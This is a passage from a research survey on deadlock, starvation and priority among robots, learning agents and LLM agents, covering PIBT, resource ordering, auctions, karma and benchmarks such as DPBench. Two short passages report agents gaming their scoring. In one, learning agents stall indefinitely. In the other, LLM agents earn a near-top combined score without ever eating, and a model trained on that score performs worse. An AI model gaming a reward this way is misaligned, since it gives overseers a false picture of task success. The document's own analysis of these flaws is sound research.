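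The proof also gives a time limit. If $D$ is the greatest distance between any two cells, measured along the shortest route, and there are $n$ robots, each robot reaches its goal within

$$D \times n$$

time steps. On an open floor of 20 by 30 cells, $D$ is 48, so a robot among 100 might in theory wait 4,800 steps. Robots normally arrive much sooner because many of them move at once.

PIBT is also fast. On an ordinary laptop, it planned routes for 1,000 robots on a map of 43,151 cells in at most 5 seconds, and the robots' travel time was on average less than 1.5 times the ideal. *MAPF-HD* (2025) cites tests with 2,000 to 12,000 robots that filled 90% of the available cells.

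### Where the guarantee lapses

A map with a dead end doesn't meet the condition. Suppose robot 1 needs to reach the last cell of a dead-end corridor and robot 2 is standing there. Robot 2 can't move aside, so the push fails and robot 1 stays where it is. This repeats at every later step, however high robot 1's priority rises.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that all robots will be at their goals at the same time. After a robot arrives, others may push it off its goal. This hardly matters in a warehouse, where a robot gets a new job as soon as it finishes the last one. But if the robots need to end up parked in particular places, they can fall into livelock, where they keep moving and pushing one another and never all settle. *winPIBT* (Okumura, Tamura and Défago, 2019) reduced livelock by letting robots plan several steps ahead.

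Many real robots have to turn before they can drive in a new direction, which undermines the proof. Yukhnevich and Andreychuk (2025), in *Enhancing PIBT via Multi-Action Operations*, point out that a robot that has to turn first can't clear its cell in a single step, so the top-ranked robot may not be able to advance. Their version plans up to five actions at a time, including turns, and ranks robots by how close they are to their goals rather than how long they have waited. The original proof doesn't cover that ranking, since a robot with a long journey could repeatedly be outranked by robots with short ones.

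An earlier planner rejects any move that would push more than one robot. *Planning over MAPF Agent Dependencies via Multi-Dependency PIBT* (2026) removes this restriction. The paper also describes a weakness of planning one step at a time. When two robots enter a corridor from opposite ends, the lower-ranked one doesn't start backing up until they meet.

*Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (Tao, Yu and Hu, 2026) keeps the one-step method and adds separate repairs for robots that turn. If two robots block each other near a dead end, the planner checks whether they have room to swap and, if so, makes the higher-ranked one back off first. If one robot has pushed another a set number of times, the pushed robot tries its possible moves in random order, a form of symmetry breaking. The method solved problems with up to 1,000 robots within seconds. It needs a push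 counter for every pair, which means a million counters for 1,000 robots. If the set number of pushes is too low, robots in a crowd keep leaving their best routes.

Okumura, Tamura and Défago (2020), in *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents*, handle unpredictable delays better by replacing the shared clock with rules about which move has to come before which. They prove that every robot still reaches its goal, however slowly some move. But all these methods rely on robots moving aside when another robot needs their space. A robot with a flat battery can't move, and a visitor's robot running different software may not give way.

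### One order for all resources

A designer can also prevent deadlock by ranking the resources instead of the agents. The designer numbers every file, tool and machine, and an agent may request only resources numbered higher than any it already holds.

In a deadlock over such resources, the agents wait in a circle, each holding something the next one needs. Under the numbering rule, each agent is waiting for a higher number than any it holds, so the numbers would have to keep rising around the circle and still return to where they started, which is impossible. For the dining philosophers, with forks numbered 1 to 5 around the table, the rule makes the philosopher between forks 5 and 1 reach for fork 1 first, so the philosophers can't all be holding one fork and waiting for the next.

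The proof doesn't cover which agent gets a resource when several are waiting. Suppose agent A requests file 1 again the moment it releases it, while agent B checks every ten seconds. If the file goes to whichever agent asks first after it is released, B may never get it, even though the system never deadlocks. Protecting B would require an additional rule, such as a separate first-come, first-served queue for each file.

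The numbering also makes agents hold files longer than they need them. An agent that needs file 9 for an hour and then file 2 for a minute has to take file 2 at the start and keep it throughout, or give up file 9 before asking for file 2. This is awkward for agents that discover what they need as they work. Designers can build the rule into the program that hands out files or write it into an LLM agent's instructions, where it works only if the agent follows it.

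### Protecting agents at the bottom

The simplest remedy for starvation is ageing, which raises an agent's priority the longer it waits. PIBT uses ageing, and its time limit depends on it. Suppose that in a computing queue, urgent jobs start with 100 points and routine jobs with 0, and every waiting job gains one point per second. An urgent job goes ahead of a routine job only if it arrives less than 100 seconds after the routine job did. Urgent jobs that arrive later than that can't delay the routine job further.

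Ageing means that some urgent jobs have to wait behind routine ones. The designer controls how often this happens by setting the urgent jobs' head start. A head start of 10 points would protect routine jobs sooner, while 1,000 would protect urgent jobs better. Ageing doesn't add capacity, so if work arrives faster than the machine can do it, every job eventually gets its turn, but waits keep growing.

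Turn-taking puts a firmer limit on waiting. If 20 agents rotate through five-second turns, none waits more than 95 seconds for its next turn. But an agent with an emergency may have to wait that long, and the machine loses some time at each changeover. Turn-taking also rewards an owner who splits one agent into two, because the pair gets two turns in each rotation.

A planner can also treat fairness as a condition that every plan has to meet. Anand, Ali and Banerjee (2026), in *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem*, define a robot's benefit as

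$$W_i = u_i - c_i k_i$$

where $u_i$ is the value of reaching its goal, $c_i$ is its cost per time step and $k_i$ is the number of steps it takes. They consider three standards of fairness. One limits the difference between any two robots' benefits to a set tolerance. Another makes the worst-off robot as well off as possible. Under the third, proportional fairness, no alternative plan may offer percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses.

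The extra conditions make planning harder. On a map of 16 by 16 cells, one of the two algorithms took between 0.6 and 34.6 seconds, while the other stayed below 0.04 seconds. The slower algorithm's longest times are too long for robots that need a new move every second. With more robots, both algorithms found a plan within the one-minute limit less often.

Limiting the difference between benefits can also make one robot worse off without helping another. Suppose one robot's delivery is worth 0.9 and another's is worth 0.2, and each robot needs ten steps, each of which subtracts 0.01 from its benefit. Their benefits are 0.8 and 0.1, although neither robot has delayed the other. To reduce the difference to 0.1, the planner would have to add a 60-step detour to the first robot's route, which would not help the second. Maximizing the smallest benefit does not by itself require such a detour.

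### Agents that overstate their urgency

Auctions discourage agents from exaggerating their urgency because an agent that bids too high may pay more than going first is worth to it. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder goes first and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose going first is worth €8 to robot A and €5 to robot B. If both bid honestly, A goes first and pays €5. If B bids €9 instead, it goes first but pays €8, which is €3 more than going first is worth to it. A gains nothing by exaggerating, since it would win with an honest bid and pay €5 either way.

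*Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to whole sets of routes. Its system chooses several priority orderings without using the agents' reports. It plans routes under each ordering, picks the plan with the greatest total benefit according to the reports, and charges payments that make honesty each agent's best strategy. If the reports affected which orderings the system considered, an agent might gain by lying to change the options. The drawbacks are that the system has to plan once for each ordering and may leave out the best ordering.

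Anand and colleagues also propose payments for their fair plans and state, without proof, that honesty is the best strategy. Their system uses the robots' costs per step to test whether a plan is fair, so a robot that misreports its costs could change which plans count as fair. The claim needs a proof that accounts for this.

Auctions measure willingness to pay, which depends on wealth as well as need. A rich company could buy priority for trivial deliveries while a clinic's robot waits. Bidders can also keep prices down by agreeing to bid low.

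Karma schemes replace money with credits that agents can't buy. Suppose two robots start with 10 credits each. Whenever they meet, the higher bidder goes first and gives the other the credits it bid. If robot A treats every trip as urgent and bids 5 each time, while B bids 1, A wins twice and has no credits left, and B has 20. A then has to let B go first until A has earned some credits back. Agents therefore do best by saving credits for the trips that matter most to them. Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed a karma scheme in 2019 for conflicts such as cars meeting at an intersection. They calculated that self-interested agents using it would do almost as well overall as agents under a cooperative central plan.

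The scheme needs a trustworthy record of everyone's credits, and it works only if agents meet repeatedly and can't get a fresh allowance by changing their names. An agent may also have a real emergency just after spending its credits. Karma compares an agent's urgent trips only with its own routine ones, so a robot carrying medicine and a robot carrying snacks can buy priority equally often if they receive the same allowance.

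## Experiments with robots and learning agents

Researchers have used experiments to study two questions that proofs about priority rules don't answer: how much time robots lose while they settle who goes first, and whether agents that learn for themselves will form a ranking.

### Robots that contest a narrow passage

In 2000, Richard Vaughan and colleagues proposed that robots could settle conflicts over floor space as many animals do, with a display instead of a fight. When two robots meet, each chooses an "aggression" level, which is only a number in its program, and the robot with the lower number gives way. *Rage Amongst the Machines* (Zuluaga, 2005) reports that these contests helped teams of robots get more done, but that no early method for choosing the number did better than picking it at random.

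Choosing the winner at random gets both robots moving, but it often sends back the one that was nearly through. Zuluaga therefore based the level on the effort or time a robot had already put in. In one version, the level depended on the robot's effort on its whole task. With six simulated robots in an office building, this beat random choice only in special circumstances. In a second version, the level rose with the time the robot had spent inside the narrow area. This worked better, and it also worked on real robots. Neither version handles queues well. If a robot deep in a corridor meets a line of robots coming the other way, it wins and the line has to back out, because the robots cannot communicate how many are waiting.

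In *Cost, Precision, and Task Structure in Aggression-based Arbitration for Minimalist Robot Cooperation*, Mitra and Shell examined whether finding the right winner is worth the time it takes. They used two round robots, each 33 cm wide, that drove repeated loops through a shared passage about 53 cm wide. One robot's loop was almost twice as long as the other's. Under fixed rank, the lower-ranked robot always backed out. Under the alternative rule, the robots displayed their investment by bumping. After each bump, a robot backed up by a distance inversely proportional to how far it had come through the passage, then drove forward until it bumped again.

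Suppose robot A has travelled 2 m into the passage and robot B has travelled 1 m from the other end. When they bump, A backs up half as far as B, so they next bump closer to B's entrance. A has then come further and B less far, which favours A even more in the next exchange. Eventually B backs out of the passage.

If the robots meet near one end of the passage, the contest is short and usually goes to the one with more to lose. If they meet in the middle of a long passage, both have come about equally far, so it matters little which one wins, but the display takes longest there. The robots back up by similar amounts and keep bumping in nearly the same place until small irregularities in their movements decide the winner. Fixed rank did better in these cases because it wasted no time. The display did worse as Mitra and Shell lengthened the passage, though they plotted only two lengths, 3.35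 m and 4.7 m, and each average came from only three runs. They also note that picking a winner at random gives, on average, a result between those of the two possible fixed orders.

A robot can shorten a display by giving up early. After a single bump, a robot's prediction of whether it would win was right about 90% of the time, and waiting for more bumps made it more accurate. A still simpler method makes both robots back up by random distances. A robot that has only just entered the passage is soon outside again, so where the robots meet affects who wins, even though neither robot measures anything.

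Mitra and Shell then used data from the real robots to build a simulator and tried many combinations of task length. The table shows the results for a 30 m passage over 20,000 simulated seconds.

| Task length of higher-ranked / lower-ranked robot | Fixed rank | Displayed investment |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m / 15 m | Lower-ranked robot makes no progress | Nearly equal laps, but costly contests |
| 20 m / 145 m | Lower-ranked robot makes hardly any progress | Lower-ranked robot wins every contest, after long displays |
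| 30 m / 30 m | Lower-ranked robot completes fewer laps | Its laps double, at little cost to the other |
| 145 m / 145 m | Nearly equal laps | Nearly equal laps |

With two short tasks, the lower-ranked robot met the other every time it entered the passage and always had to back out, while the higher-ranked robot finished more than 15 laps. With two long tasks, the same fixed ranking did no harm, because the robots seldom met, and when they did, the higher-ranked one was usually about to leave the passage. A designer who tested fixed rank only in light traffic could easily miss the starvation of the lower-ranked robot. Mitra and Shell suggest that a robot could also wait before setting out, so that it meets the other at a better place.

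### Pecking orders among learning agents

Rachum and colleagues' version of the game Chicken, called Chicken Coop, has no rule about who should win. Six agents meet in random pairs, and each sees only its opponent's ID number before choosing whether to press or yield. Each agent has its own neural network. After every 512 rounds, proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning method, adjusts the networks to make choices that brought higher rewards more likely. The agents receive no reward for rank itself.

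The researchers compared how often each of two agents pressed its claim when they met, to decide whether one dominated the other. If the shares differed by more than 0.55, they counted the agent that pressed more often as dominant. For example, if A pressed in 90% of their meetings and B in 10%, the difference is 0.8 and A dominates B. If A pressed in 70% and B in 40%, the difference is 0.3 and neither dominates. The cut-off is a judgement call, but in the four groups they examined pair by pair, every pair ended up above it.

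Of the 248 different rankings that appeared in the 300 groups, only 17 contained a cycle. The other 231 were linear, although coin tosses would produce a linear ranking only about 2% of the time.

Each group seems to have settled on its line by chance. Six agents can form 720 different lines. If each of the 17 rankings with cycles appeared in just one group, 283 groups formed lines. If those groups had formed their lines at random, they would have produced about 234 different ones, very close to the 231 that Rachum and colleagues found. The experiment is good evidence that such agents form an order, but it gives no sign that any of them had a built-in advantage.

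The experiment does not establish why lines were so common. One plausible reason is that a single network controls how an agent treats all five opponents, so an agent rewarded for pressing against one may become more likely to press against the others. This would resemble Bonabeau and colleagues' model, in which one number carries an individual's record from fight to fight.

Rachum and colleagues also compared 30 groups of 12 agents with 20 groups of 12 male mice. In both, the top and bottom ranks were least likely to be part of a cycle. This is weak evidence that similar processes produced the two results, because the researchers chose the agents' learning rate to make the match as close as possible.

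The recognition test described earlier is stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the opponent's number with a random one in a fixed share of rounds, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and trained ten groups at each setting. Dominance weakened as these replacements became more common. When the number is always random, an agent has to treat all opponents alike.

### An order that outlasts its members

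The researchers then tested whether a ranking could persist when the group's members changed. They took some agents from a group with a settled order, placed them with untrained newcomers and trained the newcomers. Each newcomer took the number of the agent it replaced. They did this 30 times for each of ten original groups.

A group of two experienced agents and four newcomers has six pairs of newcomers. The researchers counted how many of these pairs ended up in the same order as the departed agents with the same numbers. The median was 80%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

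The newcomers had never met the agents they replaced, so they must have learned the order from the two that remained. Those two still pressed against any agent with a number they had once dominated and yielded to any agent with a number that had once dominated them. A newcomer with a high-ranking number so got its way with both, while one with a low-ranking number lost heavily whenever it pressed. The newcomers probably carried these habits into their meetings with one another. If two newcomers had numbers that ranked between those of the experienced agents, each experienced agent would have treated them alike, which may explain why the order did not always carry over fully.

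If software agents behave similarly, then when an operator replaces a troublesome agent but keeps its account name, the new agent could inherit the old one's rank.

### Equal shares without turns

Agents might also learn to take turns. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) looked for turn-taking in groups of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10 agents playing the Honey-Jar Game. At each step, an agent either moves towards a jar of honey or stays where it is. The round ends when at least one agent reaches the jar. An agent that arrives alone earns 100 points. If several but not all agents arrive together, each earns a small share, which in one version is 100 divided by the group size. If the whole group arrives together, nobody earns anything.

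The agents used Q-learning, a method in which each agent keeps a table of the estimated reward for each move in each situation and updates it as results come in. They chose moves mostly at random at first and gradually settled on those with the highest estimates.

Ordinary fairness measures compare the agents' totals. One common measure divides the smallest number of wins by the largest, so 1 means perfect equality. Papadopoulos and colleagues used a version that leaves out agents with no wins, because including them would make the score zero. Under this version, the score is 1 even if A and B alternate and C never wins.

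Totals also don't show the order in which agents win. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a companion paper by Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, gives the example of two agents that play eight rounds, with the winners ABABABAB in one case and ABBAABBA in the other. Each agent wins four times in both cases, so any measure based on totals gives them the same score, although the agents alternate every round only in the first.

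The alternation measures use a sliding window with as many rounds as there are agents. With two agents, the sequence ABBAABBA contains seven windows: AB, BB, BA, AA, AB, BB and BA. The strictest main measure gives credit only to agents that win alone exactly once in a window. Four windows earn full credit and three earn none, so the score is 4/7, or 0.57.

The researchers' primary measure gives partial credit. For *n* agents, each window scores

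$$\beta = \left(\frac{f}{\tau}\right)^2 \times \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}(n-Y_\ell)}{n(n-1)}$$

where $f$ is the number of different agents that reached the jar at least once, $\tau$ is the total number of arrivals and $Y_\ell$ is the number of agents that arrived in round $\ell$. The second factor lowers the score for ties. The window AB scores 1. In the window BB, one agent accounts for both arrivals, so $f/\tau$ is 1/2 and the score is 1/4. The average over the seven windows is 0.68.

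The trained agents scored below agents that moved entirely at random, even when they could see who had won the previous round:

| Number of agents | Trained agents | Random play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.322 | 0.486 |
| 3 | 0.142 | 0.359 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.243 |
| 8 | 0.047 | 0.147 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.111 |

Random play also scores lower in larger groups because ties become more common. The chance that exactly one agent reaches the jar first falls from 82% with two agents to 19% with ten.

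The ordinary measures did not reveal the problem. With three agents, the ratio of fewest to most wins reached 0.992, and with five agents, the ratio of fewest to most points was 0.962. During training, alternation scores rose while the agents were still experimenting and fell as they settled into fixed habits.

Two agents can score below random play and still behave in an orderly way. If A wins every round against B, every window scores 1/4, well below the 0.486 that two random agents get. The companion paper reports that pairs settled into such a monopoly, which amounts to a ranking of access.

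In larger groups, however, many agents stopped winning alone partway through training and never started again. Their earnings were nearly equal mainly because they shared small rewards from ties. Groups of three without a record of the last winner did not take regular turns, and they collected 52% of the available points, compared with 87% for random play.

### Rankings of influence

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, studied influence among agents, whereas Chicken Coop and the Honey-Jar Game rank agents by access to something they compete for. The researchers trained three simulated agents, with no assigned leader, to push a box past obstacles to a target. Agents earned points when the box got closer, when they pushed it and when it arrived, and lost points for collisions and for leaving the area.

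To measure leadership, they calculated how much one agent's action would change if another agent's position or speed changed slightly. If $|\nabla_{ji}|$ is the strength of agent *j*'s reaction to agent *i*, then agent *i*'s score is

$$D_i = \sum_{j \neq i}\left(|\nabla_{ji}| - |\nabla_{ij}|\right)$$

Suppose the other two agents react to agent 1 with strengths 3 and 2, and agent 1 reacts to each of them with strength 1. Agent 1's score is (3 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 3. The agent with the highest score counts as the leader, because the others adjust to it more than it adjusts to them.

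Chen and colleagues found that the leader could change during a task, for example when the team switched from pushing in a straight line to steering round an obstacle. Agents in a useful position for the current phase tended to gain influence. The random starting values of the neural networks also affected leadership. Some teams kept one leader throughout, while in others the lead alternated.

These shifts are more informative than the finding that hierarchies emerge. The procedure identifies a hierarchy whenever one agent scores higher than another, with no minimum gap like the 0.55 in Chicken Coop. The scores always add up to zero and will almost never be exactly equal, so nearly any team would have a leader by this standard.

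Because agents lose points for collisions, an agent may also react strongly to a teammate to stay out of its way rather than to follow it. The researchers emphasise that no preset rule produced the ranking, but they chose the starting positions, placing one agent directly behind the box and the other two off to the sides.

Mao and Tino (2026), in *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, built more of the hierarchy into their model. Simulated individuals gather food in groups of three, reproduce and die. Each has an ability score that stays the same throughout its life. When a group forms, one member becomes the "speaker", and the probability that it is individual *i* depends on the ability scores $\alpha$:

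$$P_i = \frac{e^{\beta\alpha_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\alpha_j}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly ability affects the choice. Abler members also get a larger share of the food, and ability affects the number of offspring. A child's score is close to that of its stronger parent. If the parents score 100 and 102, the child inherits 101.9, to which the model sometimes adds a random mutation.

Mao and Tino recorded who listened to whom and measured how neatly these links formed layers. Their measure, borrowed from research on food webs, is 0 for a perfectly layered network and about 1 for one with no clear direction. They ran each combination of settings 20 times, for 30,000 steps each. When mutations were small (a typical size of 0.1 or less), the measure stayed above 0.9 and no stable hierarchy formed. With a typical size of 1 or 2, hierarchies formed reliably. Results varied most when the typical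 size was around 0.5. Differences in the first generation had less effect than mutation and mostly influenced how the hierarchy began.

The formula for choosing a speaker helps to explain this. If $\beta$ is 1 and three members score 101, 100 and 100, the most able member becomes speaker 58% of the time. If it scores only 100.1, its chance is 36%, barely more than one in three. Small mutations produce gaps too small to matter. Because children resemble the stronger parent, early differences also tend to fade unless mutation replaces them. The mutation size at which a hierarchy appears probably depends on $\beta$, since doubling $\beta$ affects the choice of speaker as much as doubling every gap in ability.

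The model shows how a modest advantage that brings attention, food and offspring can grow into a lasting structure. It can't show that agents would create such advantages themselves, because Mao and Tino wrote them into the rules.

### Why the learning experiments differ

Another experiment with Q-learning agents, reported in *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners* (Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, 2020), helps explain why some groups form ranks and others don't. Pairs of agents played a game called the Battle of the Exes. Each agent chose between a high-reward spot and a low-reward spot, and both got nothing if they chose the same one. A pair could end up with one agent always taking the high reward, or the two could take turns.

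| | Chicken Coop | Honey-Jar Game | Battle of the Exes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff for yielding** | −2 | 0 | Low reward |
| **Payoff for a clash** | −10 | 0 or a small share | 0 |
| **Agents know the last result** | No | In one version | Yes |
| **Typical outcome** | A line of ranks | Monopoly in pairs, many ties in larger groups | One agent dominates, or they take turns |

Payoffs account for much of the difference. In Chicken Coop, an agent loses more by challenging a dominant agent than by yielding to it, so agents have an incentive to follow the ranking. In the Honey-Jar Game, an agent that holds back while others reach the jar gets 0, and an agent that joins them gets 0 or a small share. Frequent ties are therefore expected, because rushing to the jar never earns less than holding back in the same round, and in a larger group it often earns slightly more.

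In pairs, the losing agent gets 0 points whether it holds back or ties, so it gains nothing by challenging a monopoly. When Papadopoulos and colleagues let two tied agents split the 100 points, a challenger got 50. The pairs' alternation score then fell from 0.315 to 0.230, which fits this explanation.

The test with random numbers showed that recognition matters within Chicken Coop, but recognition doesn't explain why the Honey-Jar agents behaved differently. They could also tell each other apart, because they could see each agent's position separately. Robots using Mitra and Shell's display don't need to recognize each other. The winner depends on where the robots meet, so the same robot can win one encounter and lose the next, and no lasting rank has to form.

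The kinds of order that agents can form depend on what they can remember. A Chicken Coop agent sees its opponent's number but not the result of their last meeting, so it can't learn a rule such as "you went first last time, so it's my turn". Rachum and colleagues therefore showed that ranks form when turn-taking isn't available, and agents that could remember might have alternated instead.

The same limit applies to the version of the Honey-Jar Game in which agents see only positions. Every round starts from the same positions, so agents with fixed policies will repeat the same result. Papadopoulos and colleagues say that both versions allow a perfect rotation, but fixed policies could produce one only in the version that also records the last winner. In that version, three agents could follow the rule that B wins after A, C after B, and A after C.

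The agents still failed to learn to take turns. The researchers suggest that the benefit of letting another agent win comes too many rounds later for a simple learner to connect it to that choice. In groups of ten, seeing the last winner raised the alternation score from 0.016 to 0.048, but this may not reflect better turn-taking. The extra information made the tables much larger, so the agents left more situations unexplored and may have behaved more randomly.

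Learning speed and training length also affect the result. A Q-learning agent's learning rate is the weight it gives to each new result over its old estimate. Its discount factor sets how much it values later rewards. At 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 81% of its value, and at 0.995, 99%. In the version of the Battle of the Exes where agents commit to a spot in advance, Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla report that pairs could always learn to take turns if the discount factor was above 0.995, the learning rate was below 0.5 and training lasted more than 100,000 rounds. People needed about 25 rounds to learn to take turns.

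The Honey-Jar pairs trained for only 1,000 rounds and might have moved from monopolies to turn-taking with more training. The groups of ten trained for 385,281 rounds and still did not take turns, although they faced a harder problem. In Chicken Coop, faster learning made ranks unstable in preliminary tests. The learning rates in the two kinds of experiment aren't directly comparable, because one sets how far a neural network's weights move and the other sets how quickly an entry in a table changes.

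Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla greatly shortened the learning time by penalizing agents for earning less than their opponents. If an agent had earned less over the last two rounds, they subtracted a fraction of the difference from its reward. With a fraction of 0.5, an agent that had earned 2 points while its opponent earned 8 would lose 3 points from its next reward. Pairs then learned to share the high reward within 10,000 rounds.

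The change also helped when agents could switch direction on the way to a reward. Without it, some agents learned to put off the decision indefinitely by switching back and forth, so the researchers had to set a time limit to end the round.

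## Experiments with LLM agents competing for a resource

The agents in Chicken Coop and the Honey-Jar Game started with no knowledge and learned from many rounds of reward. An LLM agent is already trained and can read a rule, describe its plan and send messages. However, it may have only a few turns to settle a conflict, and its model stays the same throughout. Researchers have tested whether such agents can avoid a standstill without practice, and some of the results also show which agent gets the resource when they do.

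### The dining philosophers

In the dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised in the 1960s, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at the same moment, each waits for a neighbour to put down a fork, and nobody eats.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) filled the five seats with copies of the same model. At each of 30 time steps, an agent could take its left fork, take its right fork, put down whatever it held, or wait. It could see the state of its own two forks and how many meals it had eaten. When an agent held both forks, the program recorded a meal and put the forks back. In the main test, all five agents chose at the same time and could not exchange messages.

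| Agents | Runs | Runs with deadlock | Group's meals per time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 0.146 |
| Random moves | 30 | 13% | 0.303 |

All five models date from 2025. The deadlock rates are rough because there were few runs. For GPT-5.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 11% to 47%, which includes the rate for random play. Random agents rarely deadlock because they seldom all do the same thing at once and often put down forks, including ones they need. GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok deadlocked more often than random play but produced more meals, so the deadlock rate alone understates how well they did.

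When the agents acted one after another, GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama never deadlocked. Claude Opus 4.5 still did in 60% of runs and Grok 4.1 in 25%, but most of these were a different kind of failure. In the failed runs, Claude chose to wait about 36% of the time and the agents ran out of steps, which the benchmark also counts as deadlock.

### Discussion, instructions and group size

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tested the worst performer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, under different conditions. With three rounds of discussion before each action, none of 20 runs deadlocked. A single round barely helped, and 87% of runs still deadlocked. They argue that one round doesn't give the agents time to settle on different roles. If all five announce that they will take the left fork, they need another round to react to the clash. The agents did what they had announced about 76% of the time. Showing them the last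 three or five time steps, without discussion, made no detectable difference.

A paragraph of instructions worked as well as discussion. The instructions were for even-numbered agents to take their right fork first and odd-numbered agents their left, which prevents a circle of waiting agents, much as numbering the resources does. Again, none of 20 runs deadlocked, though with so few runs the true deadlock rate could be as high as 16%.

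Some less specific changes also helped. Instructing agents to think about what their neighbours would do reduced deadlock to 5%. Instructing them to hold back sometimes instead of grabbing immediately reduced it to zero, but the group ate less than random agents did. Deadlock also fell to 10% with ten philosophers instead of five, since all ten would have had to get stuck at the same time.

These results show that the same model can fail or succeed depending on its instructions and the time it has to talk. Hasan and BusiReddyGari found that changing the group size also helped Llama, but they tried the other remedies only on Gemini.

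### Who eats under the ordering rule

DPBench's program also has a priority rule that the agents' instructions don't mention. If two agents reach for the same fork, the one with the lower number gets it. This can't prevent the classic deadlock, because when every agent reaches for its left fork, no two reach for the same one. But the priority rule matters a great deal under the ordering rule.

If the agents are numbered 0 to 4 so that each agent's right fork is the next agent's left fork, agents 0 and 1 both reach first for the fork between them, and the program gives it to agent 0. When agent 0 has eaten and the fork is free, both reach for it again and agent 0 gets it again. Agent 3 loses to agent 2 in the same way. Agent 4 does better because agent 0 reaches second for the fork they share, so agent 4 can often take it first. If all the agents follow the instructions exactly, agents 1 and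 3 never eat.

The published totals fit this prediction. Among the five-agent conditions, the ordering rule produced the most meals (0.733 per time step, or 22 in a run) and the lowest fairness score (0.409, where 1 means equal shares). Both figures were the same in all 20 runs, as expected if the agents followed the rule exactly.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari do not report how many meals each seat received, but a split of ten meals for agent 2, six each for agents 0 and 4, and none for the other two reproduces both figures. This split works only if each meal takes up one extra time step and the fairness score includes the usual correction for small groups. Both assumptions differ from the paper's description.

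The ordering rule therefore removed deadlock, but the tie-break probably left two agents starving. If the program instead tossed a coin for each contested fork, the ordering rule would still prevent deadlock, and agents 1 and 3 would sometimes eat. Three rounds of discussion produced fewer meals (0.557 per time step) but more equal shares (0.692), and required four to five times as many calls to the model.

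This is a lasting ranking of access, and it came from a single tie-breaking line in the program, not from the agents. A designer could easily write that line without thinking of it as a priority ordering. Someone who checked only for deadlock would have found nothing wrong.

The fairness score could also be misleadingly high. Under minimal instructions that gave the agents no goal, Gemini deadlocked every time and no agent ate, yet the fairness score was a perfect 1.

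### A high score without any meals

A follow-up, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, shows how a combined score can hide the same kind of failure. Each agent now had five turns, and the order of turns was random in each round. The score for a run was

$$r = r_{\text{nd}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{thru}} - 0.3\,r_{\text{fair}} - 0.1\,r_{\text{idle}}$$

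where $r_{\text{nd}}$ is 1 if the run ends without deadlock and 0 otherwise, $r_{\text{thru}}$ is the number of meals divided by the total number of turns, $r_{\text{fair}}$ is the variance of the agents' meal counts, and $r_{\text{idle}}$ is the share of actions in which an agent chose to do nothing.

Mistral-Small 24B averaged 0.827, close to the best score of 0.866, even though its agents never ate a meal. It avoided deadlock in 83% of its runs and lost very few points for idling. Because its agents all ate equally little, it had no fairness penalty.

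The formula can lower a group's score when an agent eats. Suppose five agents avoid deadlock and never idle. If nobody eats, the group scores 1. If one agent eats one meal, the group gains 0.5 × 1/25 = 0.02 for the meal but loses 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.048 for inequality, so its score falls to 0.972. An agent needs three turns to pick up two forks and eat, so each can eat at most once in five turns. In that time, the group scores above 1 only if at least four agents eat.

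Hasan and BusiReddyGari trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on this score. After training, it ate 0.008 meals per turn, down from 0.020. They trained it only once and did not try a different formula, so they can't say whether the formula caused the drop.

The follow-up also tested newer models, all from 2026. With five philosophers, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. These figures don't measure progress since DPBench's main test, because everyone acted at once in that test. They also don't show a ranking among the agents within a run, because the random turn order gave no seat a lasting advantage and five turns would be too few for a ranking to appear.

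### Seven small models and a limited resource

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied a resource that, unlike a fork, can serve several agents at once, such as a group of charging points. In each round, seven agents decide whether to try to use it, and the system overloads if more than $C$ of them try. The agents run on six language models, one of which is used twice. The models come from the GPT-2 (2019), OPT (2022) and Pythia (2023) families, and the largest has 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Johnson chose them because a car or a medical device could run one without an internet connection.

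The models don't discuss the conflict or reason about it. Each one receives a list of how many agents tried in recent rounds and predicts the next number. A separate program adds up the probabilities the model gives to every number up to $C$. The result, $q$, is the model's estimate of the chance that demand will stay within capacity. Agent $i$ then tries with probability

$$p_i q + (1-p_i)(1-q)$$

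where $p_i$ is its "disposition". An agent with a disposition of 1 follows the forecast, and an agent with a disposition of 0 does the opposite. If $q$ is 0.8, the first tries 80% of the time and the second 20%. Agents gain a point for trying when demand stays within capacity or for holding back when it doesn't, and otherwise lose a point.

Johnson compared five versions of the system. In the simplest, each agent tries to use the resource with probability $C/7$. The more elaborate versions add different models, dispositions that change with experience, and a mechanism that sorts agents into groups. The simplest version overloaded least when there was room for fewer than about half the agents, but the most elaborate versions did best when there was more room, with almost no overload. Johnson found a similar crossover with 11 and 15 agents.

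The ratio of capacity to population therefore matters a great deal. With room for one agent, the version with groups overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, compared with only 26% for the random rule, as calculated from probability theory. With room for five, the random rule would overload the resource in 36% of rounds, because agents following it never learn to avoid the occasional rush.
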